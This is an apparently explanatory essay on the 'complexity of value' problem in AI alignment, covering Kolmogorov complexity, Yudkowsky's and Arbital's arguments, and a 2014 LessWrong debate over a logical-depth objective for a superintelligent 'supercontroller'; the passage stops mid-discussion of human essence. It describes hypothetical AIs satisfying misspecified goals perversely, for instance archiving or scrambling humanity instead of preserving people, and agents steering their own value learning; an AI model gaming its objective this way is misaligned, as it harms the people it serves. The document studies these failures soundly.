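# The complexity of value problem: whether specifying humanity and its values is as hard as aligning an AI

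## What does it mean to say that human values are complex?

The complexity of value thesis holds that no short description of a goal captures what human beings care about. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes the alignment problem as the problem of ensuring a proper alignment between highly capable AI systems and values. This involves stating the right target, often called outer alignment, and making the AI adopt it, often called inner alignment. The thesis concerns the first part. If the thesis is true, the target has to be stated at length and exactly, and a designer who writes down one attractive principle will leave out most of what people care about.

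Much of the literature treats the target as an objective function, which scores outcomes and which an optimising system is built to maximise. A chess program's function can score a win as 1 and a loss as 0, but a machine with power over the physical world needs a score for every state of the world it could bring about. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) illustrates the designer's position with a "Golem Genie", which announces that it will return in fifty years, collect a set of consistent moral principles, and enforce them literally throughout the universe until the end of time. The genie would apply even a badly worded principle without common sense, and nobody could withdraw it.

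According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a very capable machine might have the goal of making paperclips. If so, intelligence alone would not make an AI do what is right, but building an AI that does could still be easy if "right" were easy to write down.

How much a mistake in specifying human values matters depends partly on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A hard takeoff takes days or weeks, and a slow one takes years or longer. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) debated how fast takeoff would be in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. A complete description of human values is most needed in a hard takeoff, because nobody has time to repair a bad objective function once the AI is running.

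### How long is a description?

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In the notation of Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, a tutorial on the subject, objects are strings of bits, $U$ is a decompression algorithm, and

$$C(x) = \min\{|y| : U(y) = x\},$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the description $y$. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a tiny complexity, because "print 01 half a million times" produces it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity near a million, since no program does much better than quoting the tosses. Switching to another programming language changes the figure by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. The definition puts no limit on how long the program may run.

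Conditional complexity, written $C(x|y)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ given another object $y$ as input. Shen illustrates this with a message to a friend who already has a similar string. Similarly, a publisher could send the second edition of a textbook as two pages of corrections to a printer who has the first edition, but would have to send all six hundred pages to a printer who doesn't.

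This matters a good deal for human values. Shen proves that, up to small logarithmic terms,

$$C(x,y) = C(y) + C(x|y).$$

Let $y$ be a full record of human beings and $x$ a statement of what they value. A designer normally has to specify both, but if the AI already has the record, the designer needs to supply only $C(x|y)$ more bits, which could be a small number if the record reveals the values. Knowing $y$ can shorten the description of $x$ by at most roughly the complexity of $y$, so an AI that knows little about people can reduce its designer's work only a little. How complex human values are therefore depends on what the reader of the description already knows.

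### The thesis and where it came from

The fullest statement is in *Complexity of value*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. It says that for an AI to do right things, or adequately right things, "without further looking at humans", its preferences must contain a large amount of data, so preferences that fit into a small amount of code will not produce acceptable behavior. The quoted condition is important because it requires the AI to be complete when its makers finish it, without a large amount of later human advice to fill the gaps. Arbital summarizes the thesis as "no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". A meta solution adds a level of indirection, for example by having the AI learn values from labelled data, ask about ambiguous cases, or model what its users want. The thesis leaves open whether a short meta solution exists, though Arbital adds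 that nobody currently knows one.

The idea took shape in blog essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains why evolution would give humans many values even though natural selection favours only the spread of genes. A creature that wanted only to spread its genes is possible in principle. If it reasoned well, it would need no separate taste for sugar and would have no interest in sex with birth control. But for millions of years brains could not represent such an abstract goal, or foresee that fat eaten in autumn helps an animal breed in spring. Selection instead produced brains that found more immediate things rewarding if they went along with reproduction, such as tasty food, sex, strong allies, helping siblings and discovering important truths. In Yudkowsky's phrase, the single criterion "splintered into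 a thousand shards of desire". When early humans began to plan, they planned how to get those rewards.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), published eleven days later, imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that makes a specified outcome happen by any available physical route. A user in a wheelchair, whose elderly mother is inside a burning building, tells the pump to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each patch rules out only one route. The user wanted her alive, unburned, not traumatised and still in touch with her friends, preferably without the death of the family dog and certainly not in exchange for a stranger's life. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", and that the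 complexity of all the judgments a person would make is finite but not small.

In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay to correct a common misreading. The essay is about how much it takes to make a superintelligence *want* the right thing. It does not claim that a superintelligence would be unable to predict or understand human values. An AI's understanding of those values may shorten the description it needs, but something in its objective function still has to refer to what it understands.

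*Magical Categories* (2008) applied the argument to Bill Hibbard's published 2001 proposal that simple machines could learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that engineers could then hard-wire the result as the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build the recognition it needed. Yudkowsky's conference paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) brought the arguments together for an academic audience. It argues that the problem is solvable, though not by any simple design, and recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and inherit them as a basis for further reflection.

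### Intrinsic complexity

Arbital divides the thesis into three propositions that together would imply it. One of these, intrinsic complexity, is the claim that what people value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates.

The main evidence that human values are complex is a list by the moral philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, virtue, love and friendship, a just distribution of goods, achievement, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. Some of these might be valued only as means to others, as freedom might be to happiness. Arbital proposes testing this by looking for another way to get the end. A weak optimiser might well increase freedom to increase happiness, but a powerful one would find a more efficient method, such as creating a large number of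 brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom. If that outcome seems to lack something valuable, then we value freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

The items are also complex in themselves. Arbital gives the example of a programmer who tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes a universe tiled with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. The programmer explains further and supplies some labelled examples, and the AI proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a perfect simulation. The programmer says that beliefs should be true and that relationships should be with real people. The AI asks what makes a human relationship good. Each proposal or question from the AI raises an issue that the programmer's earlier answers did not settle.

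Arbital calls this dialogue "a very bad example" that may still help intuition, which seems fair. It shows vividly that one English phrase can stand for a long series of facts. It doesn't show how long the series is, and a listener who knew people well would ask fewer questions. Arbital compares the task to writing by hand a rule that recognises pictures of cats, which it regards as impossible. Programmers did get computers to recognise cats by training them on examples, so the comparison supports the claim for goals written by hand but not for learned ones.

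### Incompressibility and the counting argument

Incompressibility is the claim that no short principle generates the long list of things humans value, and that no simple instruction will happen to produce outcomes of high value either. A long list alone doesn't show this, since a few laws can generate endless tables of planetary positions. Arbital acknowledges that nobody can refute every proposed principle at once, because people keep inventing new ones, but it gives a general reason for pessimism, which is that most strings do not compress.

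The reasoning is elementary. A string of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, so there are $2^{8000}$ such strings. To compress one of them to 990 bytes is to find a description of at most 7,920 bits. Fewer than $2^{7921}$ strings are that short, and each describes at most one object. The share of 1,000-byte strings that compress this far is therefore below

$$\frac{2^{7921}}{2^{8000}} = 2^{-79},$$

or about 1 in 600 billion trillion. Arbital gives the figure as fewer than 1 in 1,024. That is true but far too modest: 1,024 is $2^{10}$, which is roughly the bound for a saving of ten bits, and ten bytes are eighty bits. For compression to 10 bytes, the length of a slogan, the share falls below $2^{-7919}$. The general bound, from *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method*, is that at least $2^n - 2^{n-c} + 1$ of the strings of length $n$ resist compression by more than $c$ bits.

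Correcting the number strengthens the arithmetic but does little to support the conclusion, because the count treats every string as equally likely and human values were not chosen at random. The first million binary digits of pi look as patternless as coin tosses, yet a short program can print them because a simple process generates them. Human values also came from a process, and the count doesn't show whether that process adds new information at every step, like coin tossing, or follows a small rule, like the computation of pi. The evolutionary account in *Thou Art Godshatter* favours the first possibility, since it traces human motives to a long run of accidents about which signals happened to go along with reproduction. The case for incompressibility rests on that history much more than on the combinatorics. Counting does show that short principles are rare among all possible goals,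 so the burden is on anyone who proposes one to explain why it should match human values.

The count also assumes that there is only one target string. Arbital requires only that an AI achieve *enough* of the possible value, and many different descriptions might be sufficient for that. The more such descriptions there are, the more likely it is that at least one is short.

No one could close the gap with a proof, either. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, and Shen gives a theorem, due to Gregory Chaitin, that every formal theory whose theorems are true has a constant such that the theory cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. For the most natural choices, Shen puts that constant at no more than about 100,000 bits, or some 12 kilobytes. If a description of human values is longer than that, no one can prove within standard mathematics that no shorter one exists.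 Someone who thinks human values are simple could in principle settle the question by producing a short program that works, while those who think they are complex can only point to the failures so far.

### Fragility

Arbital's last proposition is that value is fragile, meaning that a small error in the description destroys most of the value of the result when an AI strongly optimises for it. If an exact specification of worthwhile happiness were 1,000 bytes long, an AI with 950 of them might produce 0% of the value instead of 95%, because the missing bytes might be the ones that require a conscious observer to have the experiences.

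The claim goes back to Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which considers what would happen if an AI had all but one of our values. Without boredom, the human wish not to keep doing the same thing, the AI would find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued the feelings people enjoy, but not the things those feelings are about, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. If the missing value were subjective experience, the future would contain genuine discoveries but nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether that last case is possible, and he claims only that more than one such omission would be fatal, not that all would be. These are thought experiments about an optimiser of unlimited power. The theorems and experiments that test the claim are covered under "How much harm would an error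 in the description do?"

Fragility is a separate claim from the other two propositions. If values were complex but not fragile, a rough description would capture most of what matters, and the length of the full description would have little practical importance. Fragility also reduces the number of acceptable descriptions, which makes it less likely that any of them is short.

### Facts have a simple core

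Arbital clarifies the thesis by contrasting values with factual reasoning. Natural selection shaped human brains to answer questions such as where to find fruit, which snakes are poisonous and who is plotting against whom. The same brains later worked out general relativity, which resembles none of those problems. This was possible because learning about the world has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. A mind that learns enough of this core from one set of problems can apply it to others, and we should expect the same of an AI.

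If the thesis is right, doing good has no simple core. An AI trained to act well on problems A, B and C may fail on D, because D depends on some part of human values that the earlier problems did not involve. Its abilities would then carry over to new situations more reliably than its values. Arbital even recommends being suspicious of an AI that produces correct moral answers with no apparent source, because it has more likely learned to say what makes its programmers trust it than found a simple core of ethics. The strength of that inference depends on one's prior confidence in the thesis. Someone less sure of the thesis would count the same answers as evidence that values do generalise.

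Arbital itself raises an odd exception. Human values evolved, and evolution runs on simple rules. A tiny program, perhaps a Turing machine with 100 states, might rerun whole evolutionary histories, create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species, and pick out one that resembles humanity. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so if such a program exists, human values are simple in the strict sense. The program would need a very short test for the right species, though, and there is no particular reason to expect one. Arbital sets the case aside because the computation would be unrealistically large and would create and destroy vast numbers of minds, which it considers morally unacceptable.

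The official thesis is narrower than the slogan about Kolmogorov complexity. The thesis is that, among feasible and acceptable methods of AI development, there is no reliably knowable way to specify an AI's goals briefly and still get enough of the possible value. This version is harder to refute with a clever construction, but it is also less mathematical than it sounds, because what counts as "feasible", "acceptable" or "enough" is a matter of judgment.

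### The case for simple values

Hedonism is the oldest rival to the view that human values are complex. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and some philosophers still defend the reduction. It is attractive because friendship, music, knowledge and achievement all tend to please, so the items on Frankena's long list might all be causes of a single good, pleasure.

Muehlhauser and Helm respond to the theory that people value only pleasure by imagining a very powerful machine built to maximise it. If the designers follow current neuroscience and define pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation, the machine could rebuild human brains so that lying motionless feels as good as anything can. If they define it as any reward signal, the machine could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each raising its signal to the highest available number.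 Other short principles have similar problems. A machine that minimises human suffering could painlessly kill everyone, and one that maximises the satisfaction of desires could rewire people to want something easy. Many people recoil from these worlds, which Muehlhauser and Helm take as a sign that people value more than pleasure.

A committed hedonist will answer that the recoil is a prejudice. That may be a respectable defence of hedonism as a theory of what is *truly* good, but it is weaker against a claim about what human beings care about, because the recoil is direct evidence of what they care about. Even if hedonism is true, "maximise pleasure" is a simple instruction only to a reader who already knows what pleasure is, and the two definitions of pleasure lead to very different universes.

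A more recent candidate comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who, on Arbital's reading, would reduce all human value to increasing the compression of sensory information. The proposal has some merit, since a scientist who finds a law or a listener who grasps the structure of a fugue does replace a mass of detail with a shorter rule, and enjoys doing so. Arbital cites the proposal only as a cautionary example, but its test of looking for a third way is easy to apply here. A machine with this goal could endlessly generate long streams of data that look random and then reveal the short rule behind each. It would score very highly without any science, music or anyone to care for.

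The desire to survive fails in a similar way. It explains countless human choices, as the older wiki entry *complexity of value* grants, but not all of them. Some have proposed complexity itself as the goal. A reply in the forum discussion *complexity based moral values* is that people value complex things, and that the complexity results from what they value and is not itself an aim. The essay *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* points out that even an AI that faithfully inherited complex human values might bring about a simple future.

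The strongest objection is that people might hold fewer values after reflection. Lists like Frankena's record what people *seem* to value. Someone who thought for long enough might decide that the dislike of repetition is a quirk of the nervous system and drop it, along with much else. The evolutionary argument explains why humans have many impulses, but not which ones a person would endorse after thinking them over. Arbital concedes that nobody can settle the thesis without first deciding what "valuable" means, for instance whether it means what people would endorse on reflection. Some values, such as the love of particular people, do seem likely to survive scrutiny, and a person who cares about variety has a reason to protect that care from being argued away. But people have different intuitions, and those who start out wanting a simple ethics may well end up with one.

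One commenter under the Arbital article doubted that it matters whether human values are complex. The commenter thought it "more or less obvious" that people are not sure enough of any simple goal to commit to it irrevocably in the near future. Even if every human being were certain of wanting nothing but as much diamond as possible, the commenter argued, nobody would be ready to commit to a concrete specification of that goal. The reply was that the degree of complexity still matters for modest tasks. If only humanity's long-term destiny were hard to specify, developers could build an AI that carries out simple requests and leave the harder problem for later. They lose that option if it is also hard to tell an AI to "paint all the cars pink" without getting galaxies tiled with pink cars.

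## Why would an AI need a description of humanity when it is switched on?

An AI cannot pursue a goal that mentions human beings until something defines what a human being is. This point became an argument about how hard alignment is in a short exchange on the forum LessWrong in September 2014. A user called sbenthall proposed an objective function that would keep human civilisation going without a list of human values. Another user, VAuroch, replied that the AI would need a specification of humanity before it could do anything, and that people able to write one would already have solved much of the problem sbenthall hoped to avoid.

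The exchange was informal, with two posts and 47 comments. It began with a talk at Berkeley by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about his book *Superintelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dates the talk to 12 September in its notice *Nick Bostrom to speak about Superintelligence at UC Berkeley* (2014). Two days later sbenthall published *Proposal* (2014), about what one would want an omnipotent machine to optimise. To avoid arguments about what intelligence is, sbenthall calls such a machine a supercontroller, defined as something arbitrarily good at maximising its objective function.

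sbenthall's proposal aimed only to prevent disaster, which sbenthall treated as a separate problem from creating a utopia. A disaster was anything that ended human history, such as a machine that killed everyone and erased every memory of them to make paperclips more efficiently. sbenthall wanted a function that would preserve human history and let it continue, and looked for one in a branch of complexity theory.

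### Logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity takes no account of how long a computer needs to unpack a description. Charles Bennett introduced logical depth in 1988 to measure the unpacking. The depth of a string is roughly the least time in which an incompressible program, one that no shorter program could replace, will output it:

$$D(x) = \min\{\text{time}(p) : p \text{ outputs } x \text{ and } p \text{ is incompressible}\}.$$

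The full definition has a further parameter, which sbenthall leaves out, for how nearly incompressible the program must be.

A string of a million ones is shallow, because a very short program prints it as fast as a computer can print. A record of a million coin tosses is shallow too, because a program that quotes the tosses is incompressible and runs just as fast.

As an example of a deep string, sbenthall suggests one whose nth digit records the answer to the nth satisfiability problem. The problem is to determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes it true. A short program can produce the string by solving the problems in order, but some of them take an enormous time. A program that quoted the answers would be fast, but it doesn't count, because the short program shows that it could be compressed. High depth therefore indicates that an object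 took a long computation to produce, which order or randomness alone does not. sbenthall guessed that human beings and their culture are deep in this sense, since evolution and history took so long to produce them.

Depth also has a relative version, $D(x|w)$, which is the least time a computer that already has $w$ needs to output $x$, using a program that is incompressible even given $w$. If $w$ contains the results of a long calculation that $x$ depends on, having $w$ saves a lot of time.

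### From a ratio to a difference

Let $h$ be a digital record of humanity at the time the objective is set, and $u$ a description of the universe at some later time. sbenthall first proposed that the supercontroller maximise

$$f(u) = \frac{D(u|h)}{D(u)}.$$

The formula was meant to balance the wish for an interesting future with the wish for one that is *ours*. sbenthall hoped that a high ratio would pick out futures that build on human history, and even worried that it would do so too strictly and make the machine needlessly hostile to extraterrestrial life.

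The commenter Manfred asked why such a future should contain people at all, when the machine could overwrite a human brain with a device for solving satisfiability problems. In *All of sbenthall's Comments + Replies*, a LessWrong page that collects one side of the discussion, sbenthall answered that this would lower the score by raising $D(u)$, which is in the denominator.

That answer leaves out half of the fraction. If the new device has nothing to do with humanity, then having $h$ does not help to compute the resulting universe, so $D(u|h)$ rises along with $D(u)$ and the ratio is about 1. In a future that continues human history, having $h$ saves work and the ratio falls below 1, so the formula gives the better score to the world without people.

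Manfred then described a livelier dystopia, in which the machine forces people to act as parts of a giant computer. sbenthall contrasted it with a world in which everybody makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition, and hoped that the formula would favour the art. Manfred saw no reason why the two worlds should differ in their depth relative to physics. While trying to show that they would, sbenthall noticed that the formula was wrong and replaced it with

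$$g(u) = \frac{D(h) + D(u|h)}{D(u)}.$$

The numerator is now the time to compute present-day humanity plus the time to get from there to $u$. The denominator is the time to reach $u$ by the quickest route. The ratio is about 1 when the quickest route runs through human history, and higher when human history is a detour. A machine that maximises this ratio will therefore look for futures in which humanity is as large a detour as possible. An almost featureless universe would score extremely high, because $D(u)$ would be tiny while $D(h)$ stayed large. Minimising the ratio would have come closer to what sbenthall wanted.

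Manfred next used an example to attack the idea of relative depth itself. A one-time pad is a secret random key as long as the message it protects. Alice, a spy, combines a very deep message with the key digit by digit. Her enemy Bob, who doesn't have the key, sees only random digits, which are shallow. Someone who has the key can describe the same digits much more briefly, as the message combined with the key, and by that description they are deep. Relative depth can therefore be far greater than absolute depth.

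If $h$ replaces the key, the supercontroller can fill the world with patterns that look like noise given only physics and are deep only to a reader who has the record of humanity. Both ratios would then become enormous. The example shows that $f$ can exceed 1, although sbenthall had listed always lying between 0 and 1 as one of its advantages.

sbenthall replied that Alice's key is random and shallow while the record of humanity is deep, and that having a random key makes no difference to how deep anything is. The reply fails on both counts.

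Bob cannot compress a program that contains the scrambled digits verbatim, but a reader with the key can, so the definition of relative depth excludes the program for that reader. A deep record can also contain any number of random digits. The accidents in a genome or a century of lottery results would serve as a key.

In the same comment sbenthall granted that something was seriously wrong with the formulas and tried a difference instead of a ratio:

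$$g(u) = D(u) - D(u|h).$$

The score, $D(u) - D(u|h)$, is the computing time that the record of humanity saves in reconstructing the future. sbenthall described it as more or less the opposite of the original idea. Minimising $D(u|h)$ alone might have led the machine to make the world trivially simple, and the $D(u)$ term was meant to prevent that. The one-time pad no longer scores well, because it makes $D(u)$ small and $D(u|h)$ large, which makes the score negative.

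### What the record was to contain

sbenthall defended the difference at length on 24 September in *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* (2014). The post asks the reader to imagine $h$ as a representation of the physical state of humanity. It would include DNA and neural architecture, cultural and technological accomplishments, and perhaps the entire record of human history.

The size of this record was part of sbenthall's answer to Yudkowsky. The post quotes Yudkowsky's argument that any substitute for human morality needs endless patches, because the system does not contain the source of its instructions. sbenthall replied that this system does contain the source, in $h$. If human values are facts about human brains and cultures, then a thorough enough record of brains and cultures must include those values somewhere, even if nobody can say where. A machine might not be able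 to find them, but $g$ was not supposed to require that. sbenthall called the device "a hack, perhaps", but thought the matter urgent enough to accept something imperfect.

The formula has a short description only for a reader who already has $h$, because the complete objective includes $h$, a very large file, as well as the one line of mathematics.

### Would the formula preserve humanity?

sbenthall's case for the difference compares two futures. In one, the processes that make up human life simply run on for another couple of thousand years. In the other, crystals that power a spreading grey goo cover the Earth, and nothing of human culture or biology remains. Take a moment in each at which the universe has the same depth. The quickest way to compute the human future is to pick up human history where $h$ leaves off, so $D(u|h)$ is well below $D(u)$ and the score is high. The record of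 humanity is no help in computing the goo, so the two terms are equal and the score is about zero.

The comparison is sound as far as it goes, but the supercontroller has more than two options. In the first thread sbenthall had noted that, roughly, $D(u|h)$ is never less than $D(u) - D(h)$. Anyone can reach $u$ by computing $h$ first and continuing from there, so having $h$ in advance cannot save more time than $h$ takes to compute. It follows that

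$$g(u) = D(u) - D(u|h) \le D(h).$$

The score has a maximum, and an exact copy of $h$ in an otherwise dull universe already reaches it, because $h$ takes a long time to compute from scratch and almost no time to copy. Two thousand more years of human life would not raise the score, so a supercontroller that maximised $g$ would have no reason to prefer living people to a good archive of them.

One commenter came close to this result by imagining a machine that puts a human population into stasis pods and then superheats the moon. sbenthall answered that heat produces entropy, not depth, so $D(u)$ would stay at about $D(h)$ and $D(u|h)$ would be low. This is correct, but it makes the score about $D(h)$, the highest available. sbenthall thought the machine could do better by freezing humanity and surrounding it with fractal grey goo, which would make $D(u|h)$ about $D(u) - D(h)$. Subtracting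 that from $D(u)$ gives the same score, about $D(h)$.

The user passive_fist had raised a similar worry about the original ratio, asking why the machine wouldn't scan everyone's brain, store the data on a hard drive in a secure facility, and kill every living person. sbenthall said that starting again without humanity's accumulated computation would score badly. But the hard drive would keep that computation. sbenthall also thought that a measure that made humanity very resilient until some later date would still count as maintaining human existence, and compared it to freezing the ill until a cure exists. Anyone who accepts that has accepted much of what worried passive_fist.

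#### Scrambling the record

Another objection came from cryptography. Key stretching makes passwords harder to guess by repeating a scrambling operation many times. Colin Percival's *Stronger Key Derivation via Sequential Memory-Hard Functions* explains that if each guess requires $2^s$ operations, trying every password with $t$ bits of entropy takes $2^{s+t}$ operations instead of $2^t$. The original Unix password function, from the late 1970s, ran a cipher 25 times to make guessing harder.

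A commenter on the second post concluded that $g$ repeatedly applies a function of this kind to $h$ and tiles the universe with the result. Another agreed that a universe can be much easier to compute with $h$ than without it, even if the computation uses none of $h$'s interesting features.

sbenthall made two replies. One was that a good deal depends on whether the scrambled value is algorithmically random, and this was a shrewd point. An ordinary hash function reduces any file to a few hundred bits. Anyone could compute a universe tiled with those bits by quoting them once and repeating them, without ever seeing $h$, so the score would be close to zero. The other was that hashing once and tiling would limit the depth of the universe. A user who has since deleted their account answered that the machine would not literally tile anything, and that it would be "more hash stretching all the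 way".

The objection in that form still holds if the machine scrambles the whole record reversibly, so that no information is lost. The shortest way to describe the result is then to describe $h$ and how it was scrambled, so having $h$ saves the full $D(h)$ and the score reaches its maximum, even though the universe contains no people and no legible trace of any. Extra rounds of scrambling don't change the score, because they add the same amount to both terms. The formula therefore gives the same score to a continuing civilisation, a frozen one and an encrypted file.

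sbenthall had foreseen that the quickest route to $u$ might depend on something inessential about humanity, and suggested replacing the minimum time with a weighted average over all the programs that produce the string. Simpler programs might get more weight. The hope was that this version, $g^*$, would slightly favour futures that continue worthwhile processes already under way in $h$. The example was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea of what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. But an average of this kind favours any computation that continues from $h$, and repeated scrambling is a very simple one.

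#### Why not just preserve the record?

The user Randaly asked why the programmers should add logical depth at all once they have specified $h$, since they could tell the machine not to let $h$ cease to exist.

sbenthall answered that if programmers could simply write "keep humanity alive", the whole derivation might be unnecessary, but that nobody knows how to state formally what is essential about humanity. The depth proposal replaces that task with the easier one of describing everything that might be relevant. Randaly pointed out that the direct instruction can use the same over-inclusive description. Depth does avoid having to define "cease to exist", but that is a small saving compared with the difficulty of specifying $h$, and it brings a risk that the machine will concentrate on parts of $h$ that have nothing to do with what matters about people.

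Randaly's argument is stronger. If any machine that keeps $h$ intact can reach the maximum of $g$, depth adds almost nothing to the instruction to preserve $h$. But neither version is safe, because "Do not let $h$ cease to exist" refers to a description, and a machine can preserve a description of humanity without preserving any humans. An instruction that refers to the people themselves has to specify which changes they can undergo and still count as the same people, or as people at all.

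### The startup argument

VAuroch doubted the depth argument but objected that the proposal would be inadequate *even if* the formula worked.

1. A superintelligence may have all the computing resources it needs, or be able to build them, but its programmers do not have them.
2. The record $h$ must be present as an input before the machine can act.
3. The programmers must therefore supply, at startup, something that yields $h$.
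4. Anyone who could correctly determine what a full specification of humanity needs would be a substantial way towards solving the complexity of value problem.
5. So the proposal leaves a substantial part of that problem for the programmers to solve first.

The first premise applies to any AI that becomes much more capable than the people who built it, whether or not its objective involves logical depth. sbenthall deliberately chose an objective that no computer can calculate exactly, assuming that a superintelligence would have effectively unlimited computing power and that engineers could look for safe approximations later. VAuroch argues that the machine's future power doesn't help the people who have to write its inputs today.

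The second premise depends partly on this design. In the formula, $h$ is a fixed record from the time when the objective is set, so without it there is nothing to maximise. Other fixed goals need different inputs. A paperclip maximiser, for example, needs a definition of a paperclip but no information about people. A goal can also refer to something without describing it in full, as "the people now living on Earth" does, and leave the machine to learn the details by observation. More generally, an AI with a fixed goal needs only some rule for scoring outcomes that is already determined when it starts to optimise. That rule might be short, but it has to be right, because a machine maximising one goal has no reason of its own to exchange it for another.

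An AI needs even less of a description at the start if its goal is not fixed. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, discusses the suggestion that programmers leave an agent's values incomplete at first and let it learn them by interacting with people. This creates a conflict between learning future values and following present ones, because an agent that already cares about something has a motive to steer the learning towards values that suit it. Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids this problem, so learning may still work. Before switching the agent on, though, the designers still have to specify correctly how its values will change.

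The third premise follows from the first two, but it combines two difficulties. $h$ may be too large for the programmers to collect or store, and they may not know what to collect. sbenthall took the objection to be mainly about size, as a limit on how complex an objective function could be at startup. sbenthall replied that the objection was serious only in a hard takeoff, since in a slower one people could correct omissions as computing capacity grew. VAuroch did not accept that extra time would reveal the errors. More capacity would also help mainly with size, while the fourth premise is about knowing what to collect.

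That premise is the most open to doubt. sbenthall objected that solving the value problem requires only part of $h$. Including the rest makes the record less likely to omit something important. VAuroch agreed that not every part is necessary, but argued that being *certain* of having solved the problem would plausibly take all of $h$, since nobody could know that everything important was there without knowing that everything unimportant was there too.

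Engineers can rarely be certain, but the proposal gives them little else to rely on. The user cousin_it had observed in the first thread that the function cannot reliably rank two nearly identical futures, one in which a person stubs a toe and one in which they don't. sbenthall thought this was beside the point, because people stub their toes all the time and humanity survives. But cousin_it's objection was about testing. A weak AI that maximised the function would not make anyone's life noticeably better, so its designers could not tell from its behaviour whether they had the right function. They would have to install it in a strong AI and hope it was right. An omission from $h$ would be just as hard to notice beforehand.

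The fourth premise depends on how the programmers make the record. If they choose what to put in, they need some idea of what matters, and their choice is already part of a moral and psychological theory. If they could copy the entire physical state of humanity, they would need no such theory. However much work the copying took, it would not bring them closer to solving the value problem, because someone can make a perfect copy without understanding anything in it. VAuroch's claim therefore holds only if people select what goes into the record.

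sbenthall wanted the second kind. Another commenter had complained that the proposal hid the very problem it was meant to solve, and sbenthall answered that $h$ could include "fleshy bits and all", leaving the needle in the haystack for someone to discover later. But the position was hard to keep up. When a different commenter pointed out that human brains are inefficient computers, and that the shortest computation would probably bypass them, sbenthall suggested encoding in $h$ "whatever we think is important about brains" and allowed that the brains themselves might move to more efficient hardware. That is selection again. It requires the programmers to decide, before the machine starts, which features of a brain a person could lose without loss.

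## Which features of humanity would the description have to include?

Programmers who need a description of humanity could either work out what is essential to human beings and record only that, or record everything that might matter and sort it later. sbenthall chose the second approach and suggested, in the discussion under *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, that people could start now by building better libraries for capturing human existence, so that a supercontroller would have as much data as possible.

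### Essence or everything

sbenthall's choice has a real advantage. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that most human values are implicit, meaning that people rely on them without being aware of it and so cannot state them fully enough for a programmer to use. Someone who records only the values that people can name will leave the others out. A broad record of brains, habits and history might still contain them.

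The commenter who accused sbenthall of hiding the problem began with transhumanism, the movement that wants people to use technology to go beyond their present biology, and asked what someone willing to give up the "fleshy bits" would keep. The commenter thought people probably won't be able to define humanity precisely enough to satisfy our intuitions until they can already build a supercontroller. But a supercontroller would need that definition from the moment it starts.

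Keeping the flesh in the record as well, which was sbenthall's answer, only puts off the question. If the machine is to protect what matters in the record, something still has to pick it out. Suppose the record lists a million separate features and a thousand of them matter. If no rule links the thousand, saying which ones they are takes

$$\log_2 \binom{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} \approx 11{,}400 \text{ bits},$$

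or about 1.4 kilobytes. This is tiny beside the record itself, which partly supports sbenthall, since people can collect most of the bulk without any theory of what matters. Unfortunately, the 1.4 kilobytes are the part that nobody knows how to write. The commenter was right that recording everything leaves this part of the problem where it was.

VAuroch's claim that nobody could be *certain* of having solved the value problem without the whole record is logically too strong. Someone packing for a sick relative can be sure of having all the medicines without packing the whole house, because they can see that nothing left behind is a medicine. If they couldn't tell medicines from other things, they would have to take everything to be sure. VAuroch's claim holds for programmers who can't reliably tell what is important, and they are the ones most likely to record everything.

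Even they would have to decide what counts as "everything". People care about rivers, pets and the night sky, none of which is part of a human body or culture. Most of the past can no longer be recorded, because nobody wrote it down. Anyone who starts without a test of importance probably can't reach VAuroch's kind of certainty.

sbenthall confessed to being "secretly very sympathetic" to VAuroch's claim and drew a gloomy conclusion from it. If the value problem really needs the full specification, people would have to have a computer able to process all of it before they could solve the problem. Otherwise they should settle for something close enough and hope for a slow takeoff.

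### Do human beings have an essence?

Recording only humanity's essence would avoid all this, if it has one. The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in a 1986 article that it doesn't. In *Human Nature*, a short book about the debate, Ramsey reduces Hull's argument to two premises: the human species has no essence, and a nature is an essence. It follows that the human species has no nature.

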